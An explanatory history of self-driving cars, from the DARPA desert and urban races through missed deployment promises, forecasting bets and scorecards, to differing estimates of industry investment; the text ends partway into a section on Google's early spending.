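# Self-driving car investment and missed deployment dates since the DARPA Grand Challenges

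## What counts as a self-driving car, and what did the DARPA races show?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer steers, brakes and accelerates in place of a human driver, using cameras, lasers, radar and maps. Engineers have built such vehicles since the 1980s, but the present industry goes back to three contests that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Defense Department, ran between 2004 and 2007. Carmakers, technology companies and investors then put tens of billions of dollars into self-driving cars, and many of them said the cars would be in general use by about 2020. The cars did not come into general use, but robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver, have spread one city at a time.

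Part of the quarrel over those dates is a quarrel about words.

### Levels, limits and the people involved

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an engineers' association. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The most important division is between Level 2 and Level 3. Up to Level 2, the technology assists the driver. The car may steer and hold its speed, but the person behind the wheel is still driving. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association, gives the example of traffic jam assist, which keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead in a motorway queue while the driver watches the road, ready to take over at any time.

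From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. A Level 3 system can still require the driver to take over. A Level 4 system needs no human ready to take over, but it works only within stated conditions. For example, a driverless taxi that serves one city and pulls over when fog comes in would be Level 4. A Level 5 system has no such limits and could drive anywhere a competent person could, including along a snowy, unmapped track.

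Engineers call the stated conditions the operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, weather and speeds in which a driving system is designed to work. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide from Newly Possible, gives the examples of one feature designed for motorway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. It also applies the levels to features rather than whole vehicles, so one car can have a Level 2 feature for motorways and no automation for side streets.

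A safety driver sits in a test vehicle, watches the system and takes over when it fails. "Driverless", in strict use, means operating on public roads with no human in the car who is responsible for driving. Remote assistance means that staff outside the car give it information or suggest a path when its software cannot reliably decide what to do. For example, if a fire hose lies across the road, the car may stop and send a picture to an office, where someone directs it to another street.

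A car with a Level 2 system might cross San Francisco while its owner sits behind the wheel with his hands in his lap. The car drove itself if "self-driving" means that a computer worked the controls, but not if it means that nobody had to pay attention, because the owner of a Level 2 car is still the driver. A robotaxi on the same trip needs nobody's attention, but it will not leave its service area, so it would disappoint a buyer who expects a self-driving car to go anywhere. A company can therefore keep a promise of self-driving cars under one definition and miss it by years under another.

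Under the loosest definition, self-driving cars already existed in the 1980s. Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich built a van that drove itself along an empty motorway, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh had vans that followed roads by camera. In *Stanley*, their paper on the car that won DARPA's second race, Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) called later results from both groups impressive but judged that driving in traffic needed more research to become reliable.

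### Two races in the desert

DARPA wanted self-driving vehicles for military use. Congress had set a goal that a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, but the research vehicles of the time were mostly slow. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) explains that the agency offered a prize because it thought this was the quickest and cheapest way to bring in people who had never worked on the problem. It barred the teams from spending federal money. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress on the second race. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, by the winners of the third race, Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008), gives the fullest account of that race and describes how their car worked and where it went wrong.

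| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | 85 km (53 miles) of streets on a former air base |
| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| First prize | $1 million, unpaid | $2 million | $2 million |
| Teams that applied | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles that started | 13 | 23 | 11 |
| Vehicles that finished | 0 | 5, four of them in time | 6, three of them without human intervention |
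| Best result | 7.4 miles (Sandstorm, Carnegie Mellon) | 6 h 53 min 58 s (Stanley, Stanford) | 4 h 10 min 20 s (Boss, Carnegie Mellon) |
| Source | DARPA | DARPA; Thrun and colleagues | Urmson and colleagues |

No vehicle came close to finishing the 2004 race. Fifteen qualified, but DARPA's results list shows that two withdrew before the start, although DARPA (2014) later said that all 15 left the gate. Four more never got clear of the starting area: one locked its brakes, one circled the wrong way and two hit walls. Sandstorm went off the track on a mountain switchback and got stuck on a bank of earth. A football-sized rock stopped another vehicle at mile 6. A third stopped on a steep hill with its engine running because it had too little throttle, and a truck called TerraMax kept backing away from bushes. Popular Science's *DARPA's Debacle in the Desert* (2004) argued that none of this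 should have surprised anyone. University robots at the time avoided table legs at one or two miles an hour, while the race required an average of nearly 15 across open country.

Nineteen months later, by DARPA's count, all but one of the 23 starters went farther than any vehicle had in 2004. DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could cover the course, so the vehicles had never been the obstacle, and the Stanford team treated the race as a software problem. (The report to Congress gives Stanley's time as 50 seconds shorter than the team's own figure, apparently by mistake, since Vision Systems Design's *Stanford's Stanley wins DARPA Grand Challenge* also gives the longer time.) The event cost DARPA about $7.8 million plus the prize, not counting what the teams and their sponsors spent.

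The 2005 course was difficult, but it tested only a narrow kind of driving. Two hours before the start, each team received a disc with 2,935 GPS points, the width of the permitted corridor and the speed limits. The vehicles therefore did not have to choose a route, but they did have to sense the ground ahead. In Beer Bottle Pass, a steep descent beside a sheer drop, the GPS corridor matched the ground so badly that Thrun and colleagues think a robot following the points blindly would probably have failed. The organisers deliberately kept the vehicles from having to deal with moving traffic. When Stanford's vehicle, Stanley, caught up with H1ghlander, a Carnegie Mellon vehicle, at mile 101.5, officials paused H1ghlander so that Stanley could pass it as if it were a parked car. The course also had no pedestrians, traffic lights or snow. The Stanford team acknowledged that Stanley could not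 drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks.

### The mock city of 2007

The Urban Challenge added traffic to the test. On the streets of the disused George Air Force Base in Victorville, California, the vehicles had to keep to their lanes, take their turn at junctions, park, and share the road with one another and some 50 cars driven by DARPA's people. According to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007), 150 officials judged the event using the California Driver Handbook. Boss, a converted Chevrolet Tahoe, beat Stanford's Junior by about 19 minutes and Virginia Tech's Odin by 26. Second place paid $1 million and third $500,000, according to MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007). Virginia Tech (2007) put the course at 60 miles, the length DARPA had announced beforehand, while the Boss team gives 85 km (about 53 miles) for the final.

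Even the three leaders drove oddly at times. Boss made two unnecessary U-turns, which added two miles to its route. Junior repeatedly looped around one part of the course, and a GPS error put Odin partly off the road. There was one collision between two robots, at very low speed and without damage. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* also describes robot traffic jams and TerraMax, in its third attempt, heading straight for the old base shop.

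The winner's smaller faults are more informative. In a qualifying run, Boss backed off a kerb, detected the dust it had raised as a solid obstacle, and turned its wheels back and forth for about a minute. Its software classed an object as a vehicle based solely on whether it had moved recently and was in a lane or car park, so Boss would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car.

Urmson and colleagues list pedestrians, traffic lights, varied weather and dense traffic as conditions of a real city that the race lacked. DARPA also gave teams a map of the drivable roads, with speed limits and details of the junctions, so the cars had data for every street they met. Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, wrote in *Toward Robotic Cars* (2010) that none of the contests had dealt with slow changes to the road network, such as moved lanes and construction zones. The qualifying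 courses in Victorville did include construction areas and a blocked road, so his claim slightly overstates the gap. But DARPA had staged these obstacles on a small network that every team had on file, and Boss never needed to go faster than 30 miles an hour. Boss had nobody inside, but it was not driverless in the strict sense because the public was not on those roads.

### From the races to Google

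DARPA's retrospective page, *Grand Challenge*, credits the races with creating a research community and a change of mindset. The claim about community is supported by the number of people from the races who later worked together at Google. The company began its self-driving project in 2009 under Thrun, who already worked there, and it had also helped sponsor Stanford's racing cars. Mike Montemerlo, the second author of the Stanley paper, joined him, as did Chris Urmson, who had been technical director of the Carnegie Mellon team and later ran the Google project. Bryan Salesky and Dave Ferguson, also from the Boss team, followed, and each later co-founded a self-driving company.

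Anthony Levandowski, another founding member of Google's project, came from a team that had not placed in the races. His Berkeley group had built a riderless motorcycle, which DARPA lists as withdrawn before the start in 2004 and which did not get past the qualifying event in 2005. Google kept the project quiet until October 2010. In 2016 the project became a separate company, Waymo.

### Possible, and how reliable?

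After the 2007 win, William "Red" Whittaker, the robotics professor who led the Carnegie Mellon team, said that "once the perception of what's possible changes, it never goes back" (Electronic Design, *Boss Collects $2 Million Paycheck DARPA Urban Challenge*). He was right about what is possible, because a single success is enough to show that a computer can drive a car 132 miles across desert it has never seen, or through four hours of light traffic, with nobody aboard.

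A race is a poor way to measure how often a self-driving car fails. The Stanford team's test log was a better measure because it tracked the average distance between failures serious enough that the safety driver had to step in. That distance rose from about one mile in December 2004 to 20 by July 2005, and the team's car, Stanley, drove the last 418 miles before the qualifying event without such a failure. Those 418 miles cannot distinguish a car that fails every thousand miles from one that fails every million, though the improvement could understandably make people optimistic. In the race itself, Stanley's laser data stalled 17 times, which put phantom obstacles on its map and caused four marked swerves, one of them up onto a bank. The team maintains, fairly, that the car was never in danger, since the bank was drivable and the desert empty. The same swerve could have killed someone if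 a lorry had been coming the other way.

The Boss team had tested harder, with more than 3,000 km of autonomous driving and a playbook of over 250 situations, but Urmson and colleagues still called the verification of urban driving systems an unsolved problem. They worried that a car could learn to pass the listed situations and remain fragile in others, and they expected that their method would not be enough for a car on the market. They also suggested that a car could be less perfect if it could ask a person for help when it got stuck. By their estimate, Boss might have asked three times during the final and saved about 15 minutes. This was an early version of the idea of remote assistance. The estimate also gives a rough measure of the technology at the time, since the best car in the field might have asked for help about every 80 minutes on a closed course.

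Thrun was leading Google's year-old self-driving car project when he wrote *Toward Robotic Cars*. He concluded that perception, planning and control were all in place, but that the DARPA systems were "still far too unreliable for practical use". He wrote that sensors, computers and software would have to become orders of magnitude more reliable before a robotic car could match a human driver, and that the only way to achieve this was to invest massively.

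## What dates were promised, and how far off were they?

Two years after Thrun's article, his employer, Google, gave the public a date. On 25 September 2012, California's governor signed a law on self-driving cars at Google's headquarters, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin spoke at the ceremony. *Google's Sergey Brin* (2012), a blog's copy of a news report, quotes him as saying "You can count on one hand the number of years" before ordinary people could experience self-driving cars. *Google's Self-Driving Cars Made Legal In California* (Jackson, 2012) reports a weaker claim, that Brin hoped the cars could drive on public streets within five years. Brin also predicted that day that self-driving cars would be commercially available within a decade.

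Waymo opened its first robotaxi service in Phoenix in 2020, according to EVMagz (2026). That was three years late if the promise is remembered as "five years", or two years early if it is remembered as "a decade". Consumers still could not buy such a car at the start of 2026.

### Hopes, plans and odds

A statement that gives a date can be a goal, a launch plan or a probability forecast. Missing a goal does not necessarily mean the speaker made a false prediction, and a single outcome cannot refute a 60% forecast. A missed launch plan is the easiest to hold against a company, because the company chose the date and controls much of the work.

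Chris Urmson, who was head of Google's project by 2015, expressed his best-known date as a hope. At a TED conference that year, he said that his 11-year-old son was due to take his driving test in four and a half years and that the team was committed to making sure that didn't happen, MyJoyOnline reported. That October, a journalist asked him when people might be able to buy a self-driving car. He indicated four years, according to *Google's self-driving cars are coming sooner than you think* (Levin, 2015), and mentioned his son again: "My goal is for him not to need a driver's license."

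In a press release of 16 August 2016, reprinted by Electrek (2016), Ford announced a high-volume Level 4 vehicle for ride sharing in 2021. Durbin (2016), in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, added that the car would have no steering wheel or pedals and that sales to consumers would come later. This was a limited promise by the standards of the time, since a Level 4 fleet can stay inside one city, but Ford did not keep it. In his latest yearly review of the field, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks names only three companies that have run taxis in the United States with no human driver aboard: Waymo, General Motors' Cruise and Amazon's Zoox.

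More recent launch plans are made only a few months ahead, and their record is mixed. Waymo added Austin and Atlanta in 2025, as it had said it would. It then named Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando for 2026. Service began in Miami in January and in the other four cities on 24 February, bringing Waymo's total to ten metropolitan areas (Associated Press, 2026, *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*).

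Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in October 2025 that Tesla's taxi service in Austin would grow from about 30 cars to 500 by the end of the year. By November he spoke of doubling the fleet. He also wanted the service to reach six more cities by the end of 2025, but Brooks found it in none of them when the year ended. A Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat of the Austin cars to step in if needed, so they were not strictly robotaxis.

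At least one dated claim is still open and backed by a bet. In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, the programmer Jeff Atwood announced that John Carmack, also a programmer, had bet him $10,000, payable to charity, that Level 5 cars would be commercially available for passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. The only exceptions in their terms are natural disasters and emergencies, so a robotaxi that stays within its service area would not win Carmack the bet.

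### How to measure lateness

The slip is the number of years between the promised date and the date the promise came true. It does not take account of how far ahead the speaker was looking, and a two-year slip means more on a one-year promise than on a ten-year one. The slip ratio corrects for this:

slip ratio = (date met − date of statement) ÷ (date promised − date of statement)

Brin's five-year remark came true in a narrow sense after about eight years, a slip of 3 years. The ratio of actual to predicted time is 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6, where 1 means the speaker was exactly right.

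For unmet promises, the table gives the delay up to 1 January 2026, the date of Brooks's scorecard, as a minimum. Where a speaker named only a year, the table uses 31 December of that year as the deadline, the most generous reading.

| Speaker and date | Kind | Claim | Due | Outcome | Slip in years (ratio) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, Sept 2012 | Hope | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | Sept 2017 | Met narrowly, in Phoenix in 2020 | 3 (1.6) | *Google's Sergey Brin*; EVMagz |
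| Urmson, Oct 2015 | Hope | A car to buy, so that his son needs no licence | Oct 2019 | Unmet | At least 6 (at least 2.5) | Levin |
| Most car executives, by Oct 2015 | Informal forecast | Commercial self-driving car a decade or more away | 2025 or later | No car on sale, but robotaxis in Phoenix from 2020 | None, or 5 years early | Levin; EVMagz |
| Christiano, April 2016 | Probability | 60% chance of self-driving ride-hailing in 10 US cities | July 2023 | Feb 2026, by invitation in some cities | 2.6 (1.4) | Associated Press for the outcome |
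| Ford, Aug 2016 | Launch plan | High-volume Level 4 vehicle for ride sharing | End of 2021 | Unmet | At least 4 (at least 1.7) | Electrek; Brooks |
| Carmack, 2022 | Wager | Level 5 cars available in major cities | 1 Jan 2030 | Open | Not yet due | codinghorror |
| Christiano, July 2023 | Probability | Even chance of robotaxis in 10 of the 50 largest US cities | Jan 2026 | Feb 2026 at the earliest | 0.1 or more (1.0 or more) | Associated Press for the outcome |
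| Waymo, by Jan 2025 | Launch plan | Open Austin and Atlanta | End of 2025 | Met | None | Brooks |
| Musk, 2025 | Hope | Tesla service in six more cities | End of 2025 | In none at the deadline | Too recent to measure | Brooks |
| Musk, Oct 2025 | Launch plan | 500 Tesla taxis in Austin | End of 2025 | Target cut to about 60 in November | Too recent to measure | Brooks |
| Waymo, 2025 | Launch plan | Open five more cities | End of 2026 | Met in Feb 2026 | None, 10 months early | Brooks; Associated Press |
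| Waymo, Feb 2026 | Launch plan | Over a million rides a week | End of 2026 | Open | Not yet due | EVMagz |

The long-range statements that have come true have ratios of 1.6, 1.4 and 1.0, which average about 1.3. That average is too low to use as a correction factor for other promised waits, because it excludes statements that have not yet come true, and late ones take longer to come true. Urmson's and Ford's statements are among those excluded, and their ratios are already well above 1.3 and rise every month.

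The ratio also exaggerates the lateness of short promises. A one-year delay gives a ratio of 5 on a three-month promise but only 1.1 on a ten-year promise. The ratio depends on what counts as success, too. If Brin's "ordinary people" means people across the country and not just some residents of Phoenix, his prediction has still not come true and its ratio is at least 2.6.

Only Waymo met any of its promised dates, and it set those dates no more than about a year or two ahead. When it set them, the company was repeating in new cities what it had already done elsewhere, which is much easier to schedule than the completion of an unfinished technology.

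### Christiano's bets

Early in 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, bet at even odds that ride-hailing in self-driving cars would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Nearly everyone he spoke to disagreed, so he made similar bets about a dozen times. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60%. He had spent 10 to 20 hours learning about the field and an hour or two on the forecast itself. He relied mainly on the general argument that seven years is a long time and that people seemed too confident in extrapolating from the technology's current limits.

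With a 60% chance of winning, an even-odds bet of $100 has an expected profit of $20 (0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $100). Christiano said that he gave himself little edge because he mainly wanted to stake out a position. Someone who takes the other side presumably thinks the chance is below 50%, but the odds don't show whether they put it at 45% or 5%.

He lost the bets. When they came due, he thought Phoenix might have been the first city to qualify, starting in 2022, and that San Francisco was close. Some readers argued for a more generous count. One listed the places where Cruise was operating, had announced a service or was probably about to start one, which came to eight cities, still short of ten. Another replied that in San Francisco Cruise had a fairly exclusive waitlist and gave many users rides only between 10 pm and 5 am, in half the city.

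The lost bets count against Christiano, but only modestly. All dozen depended on the same event, so they amount to one observation. Christiano had given the event a 60% chance, and so a 40% chance of not happening, while a sceptic who said 10% would have given it a 90% chance of not happening. The result therefore favours the sceptic by 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25 to 1. In 2023 Christiano thought he should have said 30% to 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. He thought the exact date was highly contingent and that the pandemic had been a major setback for ride-hailing.

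The later openings give this view some support. Ten metropolitan areas had service 2.6 years after the deadline, and the forecast had spanned a little over seven years. If only one or two cities had had service in 2026, the people who called his odds crazy would have a much stronger case. But a near miss does not show that 35% was the right number, since forecasters who had said 15% or 50% could defend their numbers in much the same way.

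In July 2023 a reader asked whether Christiano would take the same bet again for July 2028. The reply was yes, and was evidently written by Christiano because it refers to "my 60%". It gave a median estimate of 2.5 years, or January 2026, for when a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in 10 of the 50 largest US cities.

Some of the original bets also required the service to cover more than half of the commutes in each city. Christiano calculated coverage by multiplying the share of days on which the cars could run by the share of trips whose endpoints lay in the service area. A service that ran on 90% of days and covered half the trips would score 45% and fail. His median forecast for this version was 3.5 years, or January 2027. He had first written 2 and 2.5 years but changed both numbers within a minute of posting, and he cited this as a sign of how unstable they were.

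On a simple count, the 2.5-year forecast was off by about a month. Waymo already served Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami, and the four openings of 24 February 2026 brought the total to ten. But Orlando may not count under the city-size rule. It had about 308,000 residents at the 2020 census, too few to rank among the 50 largest cities, although its metropolitan area is easily among the 50 largest. Without Orlando, Waymo had nine.

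Nearly three years after his reply, Christiano noted that Waymo's website listed 11 cities and assumed all were among the 50 largest. He was wrong about Orlando if the rule refers to cities proper, but if he was right about the others, ten remain. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026) lists three more launches planned for later in the year, in Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego. Those launches would settle the point however the cities are counted.

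The other condition was that a member of the public could hail a car. According to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026), which announced the four February openings, the first rides were only for selected people who had downloaded the app. Dallas later dropped its waitlist, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Waymo autonomous rides now open to public in Dallas as waitlist ends*. Christiano thought a few cities still had waitlists and guessed that his condition would be met a little before the three-year mark. That would give a slip ratio of up to 1.2, compared with 1.0 if invitation-only service counts.

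This is a good result for a forecast that took him little effort, and it is better than his result from 2016. The forecast was also easier, because the cars were carrying passengers by 2023. He had to estimate how fast a working service would spread, rather than when one would exist, as he did in 2016.

### Brooks's predictions and how he scores them

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and space travel, and promised to review them every January until 2050. He had worked in AI for four decades, taught at MIT and founded several robot companies. Most of his predictions have the form "no earlier than" a stated year, so the event may happen much later or never.

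These are his predictions about taxi services. The last column is based on a looser standard than his own, which allows a service to use remote assistance, as Waymo's does.

| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | No earlier than | If remote assistance is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Roughly right: Phoenix in 2020 was slightly early |
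| Such services in 10 major US cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Right: 10 metropolitan areas in Feb 2026, without the dual use |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Open, and very likely right |
| A driverless taxi service in one major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere within its area | 2032 | Wrong by about eight years: San Francisco in 2024 |
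| Driverless taxis on all streets of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Open |

Brooks classes his 2032 prediction as "hemming and hawing" rather than a plain miss. He uses this category for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but work differently from what companies had promised. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years sooner than he had predicted. But he wrote that humans were still in the loop, and that this was not what everyone had been expecting. He had dismissed Cruise's San Francisco service on similar grounds, after Cruise admitted that people were intervening a few percent of the time.

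This scoring is arguably too strict in Brooks's favour, since a "no earlier than" prediction is safer when it is harder for an event to count. The same strictness makes executives who promised something *by* a date more likely to fail. Brooks reproduces a chart of 20 predictions that major executives made no later than 2017, and reports that 18 of them were due by the end of 2025 and that none had come true, even late. A more lenient judge might credit a few of those 18, but would also have to mark the 2032 prediction wrong.

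In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks loosened his rule to count services with remote operators towards the 50 cities, but not those with a safety driver in either front seat. He then declared that prediction correct 18 months early, because Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty during 2027 to prove him wrong. He is very probably right. But loosening the rule did not change his verdict, and in the same post he used Waymo's taxis as his first example of something that only appears to have arrived.

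A serious argument for the strict reading is that companies had promised cars that needed no human help, and the business case rested on saving the driver's wages. According to Brooks, Waymo still employs remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open, and customer agents. These workers cost money, and Brooks is right to count that against promises of cheap transport.

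Brooks's prediction, however, was about when a "driverless taxi service" would exist, and in 2024 a passenger could ride across San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. His better defence is that he specified arbitrary stops. After two dozen rides in 2025, he complained that Waymo chose where to pick him up and rarely dropped him right at his house.

Brooks himself points out another weakness of the format, which is that a "no earlier than" date can be correct and still mislead anyone who reads it as an estimate of when something will happen. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. The share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so the prediction is safe, but he now calls it probably "wildly optimistic". After eight years of scoring his predictions, Brooks concludes that he was a little too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic.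 His date for the spread of robotaxis to ten cities was close, and closer than Christiano's.

### Did the people building the cars believe the dates?

Christiano rejects the common view that people were wildly overoptimistic about self-driving cars. Almost everyone he talked to in 2016 thought that 50% was too high a probability for self-driving cars operating in ten cities by July 2023, and the three who worked on self-driving cars told him it seemed crazy. He argues that the evidence for general optimism consists of company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk's statements. High valuations do not require confidence, because an investor who sees a 10% chance of a business being worth $500 billion can reasonably value it at about $50 billion today while expecting it to fail.

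Three practitioners are a tiny sample, and Christiano was recalling their opinions seven years later. The bets are firmer evidence, since about a dozen were accepted at even odds. But they mostly show that sceptics were easy to find in his circle.

The public record supports him more than one might expect, because some of the scepticism was public. Thrun's 2010 article and the Boss team's paper contained strong doubts about reliability. Levin mentioned in October 2015 that most car executives were predicting a commercial self-driving car in a decade or more, and Brooks published his whole list in 2018. But Ford's plan and the executives' predictions on Brooks's chart count against him, since they are hard to blame on vague headlines.

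Some of these predictions conflict less than they seem to because they were about different things. Ford promised one kind of vehicle for ride sharing by 2021, while Christiano's bet required public service in ten cities by 2023. An engineer at Ford could have believed in the company's plan and still given Christiano's ten cities a 30% chance. The record suggests that at least some of the people responsible believed the early dates. Urmson, who ran the leading project, twice said he hoped the technology would be ready by his son's sixteenth birthday.

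Executives also had reasons to name early dates whatever they believed. Brin was speaking at the signing of a law that his company's cars needed. Ford's press release gave the 2021 target alongside a $75 million investment in Velodyne, a maker of laser sensors, and plans to double its staff in Silicon Valley, so its audience included investors and engineers. Tesla's promise helped sell its driving software. Brooks writes that many buyers paid for the software in cash because they expected their cars to earn money as taxis when they weren't using them, and he admits that he fell for the idea himself. In 2024, he writes, Musk announced that the service would use specially built vehicles instead. An executive who names a late date risks immediately losing staff and capital to a bolder rival, while the embarrassment of missing an early date comes years later and may fall on a successor.

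Journalists and critics then favor bold dates, which make headlines when they are announced and again when they are missed. The cautious majority got one sentence in Levin's article, under a title about Google's cars coming sooner than you think. Lists of past predictions usually leave out executives who said "a decade or more", as well as promises that companies kept, like Waymo's for Austin and Atlanta. Brooks's 0 out of 18 is therefore good evidence that confident public dates from that period were unreliable, but it cannot show what the typical engineer expected, because a chart of executives' public predictions omits people who declined to name a year.

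## How much was spent, and what became of the programmes?

The early dates helped companies raise money, but nobody knows exactly how much. Published estimates of investment in self-driving cars range from $10 billion to $231 billion. They differ mostly because they count different things as investment, variously including the purchase of a chip-design company, multi-year pledges and engineers' salaries. Development alone has probably cost more than $30 billion.

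### What the published totals count

In 2017 Brookings, a Washington think tank, found no public estimate of total investment in self-driving cars and made its own. It searched press reports, company filings and a venture capital database for deals announced between August 2014 and June 2017. It found more than 160, with announced values that "approach $80 billion", or "more than $80 billion" according to a heading in the same report. The deals included acquisitions and partnerships as well as new funding, and some involved chip and sensor makers. Brookings thought the true total was significantly higher, because companies rarely disclose their research budgets and the search covered only English-language sources.

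But the $80 billion may also overstate spending on self-driving development. In March 2017 Intel agreed to buy Mobileye, an Israeli company whose main business was camera systems that assist drivers. The price was $15.3 billion, according to Autovista24's *Risk-averse auto players account for only 5% of the investment*. If Brookings counted that deal, as its method implies, nearly a fifth of its total went to Mobileye's shareholders rather than to development.

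Some announced investments are never paid in full. In May 2018 SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, announced that it would invest $2.25 billion in General Motors' Cruise. It would pay $1.35 billion of that only when the cars were ready for commercial use, according to *Start me up*, an investment analysis by the consulting firm McKinsey. SoftBank never paid that part. In 2022 GM bought SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion and invested the unpaid $1.35 billion itself. Adding up these announcements would give $5.7 billion, but Cruise received only $2.25 billion.

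The Information, a technology news site, tried to measure spending rather than deals. It estimated in 2020 that 30 companies developing fully self-driving cars had spent at least $16 billion, according to a summary titled *Apple and Its Rivals Have Spent $16 Billion on Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo, Cruise and Uber accounted for about half of the total, and Apple, Baidu, Ford and Toyota for most of the rest. The estimate excluded Tesla.

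Most of the money paid for engineers, road tests, map data and the staff who monitored the tests. A test car cost $250,000 to $500,000, so Waymo's fleet of up to 600 would have cost at most $300 million, less than a tenth of The Information's $3.5 billion estimate of Waymo's spending. Of all the totals, The Information's comes closest to the cost of developing a self-driving car, but it relies on estimates for companies that did not publish their spending.

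### Where the $100 billion came from

By 2022 a much larger figure was circulating. Hagerty's motoring newsletter *Never Stop Driving #22* reported that investors had spent $100 billion on research and development, and traced the figure to a Bloomberg article that drew on McKinsey. McFarland's *Self-driving cars were supposed to take over the road. What happened?* also cited McKinsey, but for "more than $10 billion" since 2010. The Daily Upside's *Crash Dummies* credited McKinsey with a figure of some $200 billion by 2021. The largest of these figures attributed to McKinsey is about 20 times the smallest.

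The likely source is McKinsey's *Mobility's future*, which covers the decade to 2020. McKinsey found that investors had put nearly $330 billion into more than 2,000 mobility companies of all kinds. Of this, $206 billion went to "autonomous-vehicle (AV) technologies and smart mobility", which is presumably The Daily Upside's $200 billion. But smart mobility consists mostly of ride-hailing companies, whose cars have human drivers. McKinsey put ride-hailing at $83 billion and said it was over 80% of smart mobility, so smart mobility as a whole came to between $83 billion and $104 billion. Subtraction gives the self-driving part:

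at least $206 billion − $104 billion = $102 billion

at most $206 billion − $83 billion = $123 billion

$100 billion is a fair reading of McKinsey's data, but calling it research spending on self-driving cars is wrong. About $51 billion of it went to semiconductor companies and $36 billion to makers of driver-assistance parts. That leaves $15 billion to $36 billion for everything else in the category, including the companies that were building robotaxis.

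Bloomberg may have used a different number, since the same analysis also gives just over $100 billion for 17 technologies, including batteries. An earlier edition, McKinsey's *111 Mrd. US-Dollar seit 2010*, gives $111 billion for new mobility technology in general. McFarland's $10 billion matches none of these totals and may be a typo for $100 billion.

McKinsey's newest count, in *The road ahead for mobility investment* (2025), puts disclosed investment in "autonomous" companies since 2010 even higher, at $231 billion, up from $161 billion in slides that McKinsey (2022) presented in Norway. The extra $70 billion came largely in years when robotaxi companies struggled to raise money, so most of it probably went to other businesses or reflects a change in McKinsey's categories.

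McKinsey's *Looking under the hood*, the source of the new total, lists Mobileye, at $17.4 billion, and ARM, at $31.5 billion, among the large recipients. ARM is a British company whose processor designs are used in most of the world's phones. If McKinsey put both companies in the autonomous category, they account for more than a fifth of the $231 billion.

| Count | Total | Period | What it includes |
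|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | About $80 billion | Aug 2014 to June 2017 | Announced deals, including acquisitions, partnerships and chips |
| The Information | At least $16 billion | Up to early 2020 | Estimated development spending by 30 companies, without Tesla |
| McKinsey, self-driving part | $102 to $123 billion | 2010 to 2020 | Investment in companies, including $87 billion for chips and driver-assistance parts |
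| McKinsey (2022) | $161 billion | 2010 to May 2022 | Disclosed investment in 464 companies |
| McKinsey, newest count | $231 billion | 2010 to 2024 | Disclosed investment, including chip companies |

These totals cannot be added together, because they often count the same money at different stages. SoftBank's $900 million payment to Cruise was an investment by McKinsey's method, and the same money became development spending by The Information's method once Cruise used it to pay its engineers. The totals also don't form a series that shows how spending grew over time. The Detroit Bureau, a car-industry news site, wrote in 2022 that the industry had spent $16 billion by 2020 and that the number had since risen to $100 billion. That would mean the industry spent $84 billion in two years, over five times all its earlier spending.

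McKinsey's totals also leave out carmakers' in-house research, which it put at more than $200 billion since 2014. It estimated that about 80% of that was for electrification, which leaves at most about $40 billion for self-driving, connected cars and everything else.

A rough minimum for development spending is $34 billion, assuming Waymo had spent the money it raised between 2020 and 2024 by the end of 2025. This total starts with The Information's $16 billion and adds the roughly $6.7 billion that Cruise lost from 2020 to 2023, according to GM's annual reports. It also includes Waymo's three funding rounds of $3.2 billion, $2.5 billion and $5.6 billion, as reported in NBC Los Angeles' *Alphabet's self-driving unit Waymo closes $5.6 billion funding round*. (The article gives their total as $11.1 billion, but they add up to $11.3 billion.) The true figure is higher because this leaves out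 what every other company spent after early 2020.

### One project, then a rush

Until 2015, Google's project was by far the largest. According to documents from Waymo's later lawsuit against Uber, it cost $1.1 billion from 2009 to 2015, or about $160 million a year. Google could easily afford this, and the project had no outside investors waiting for a return.

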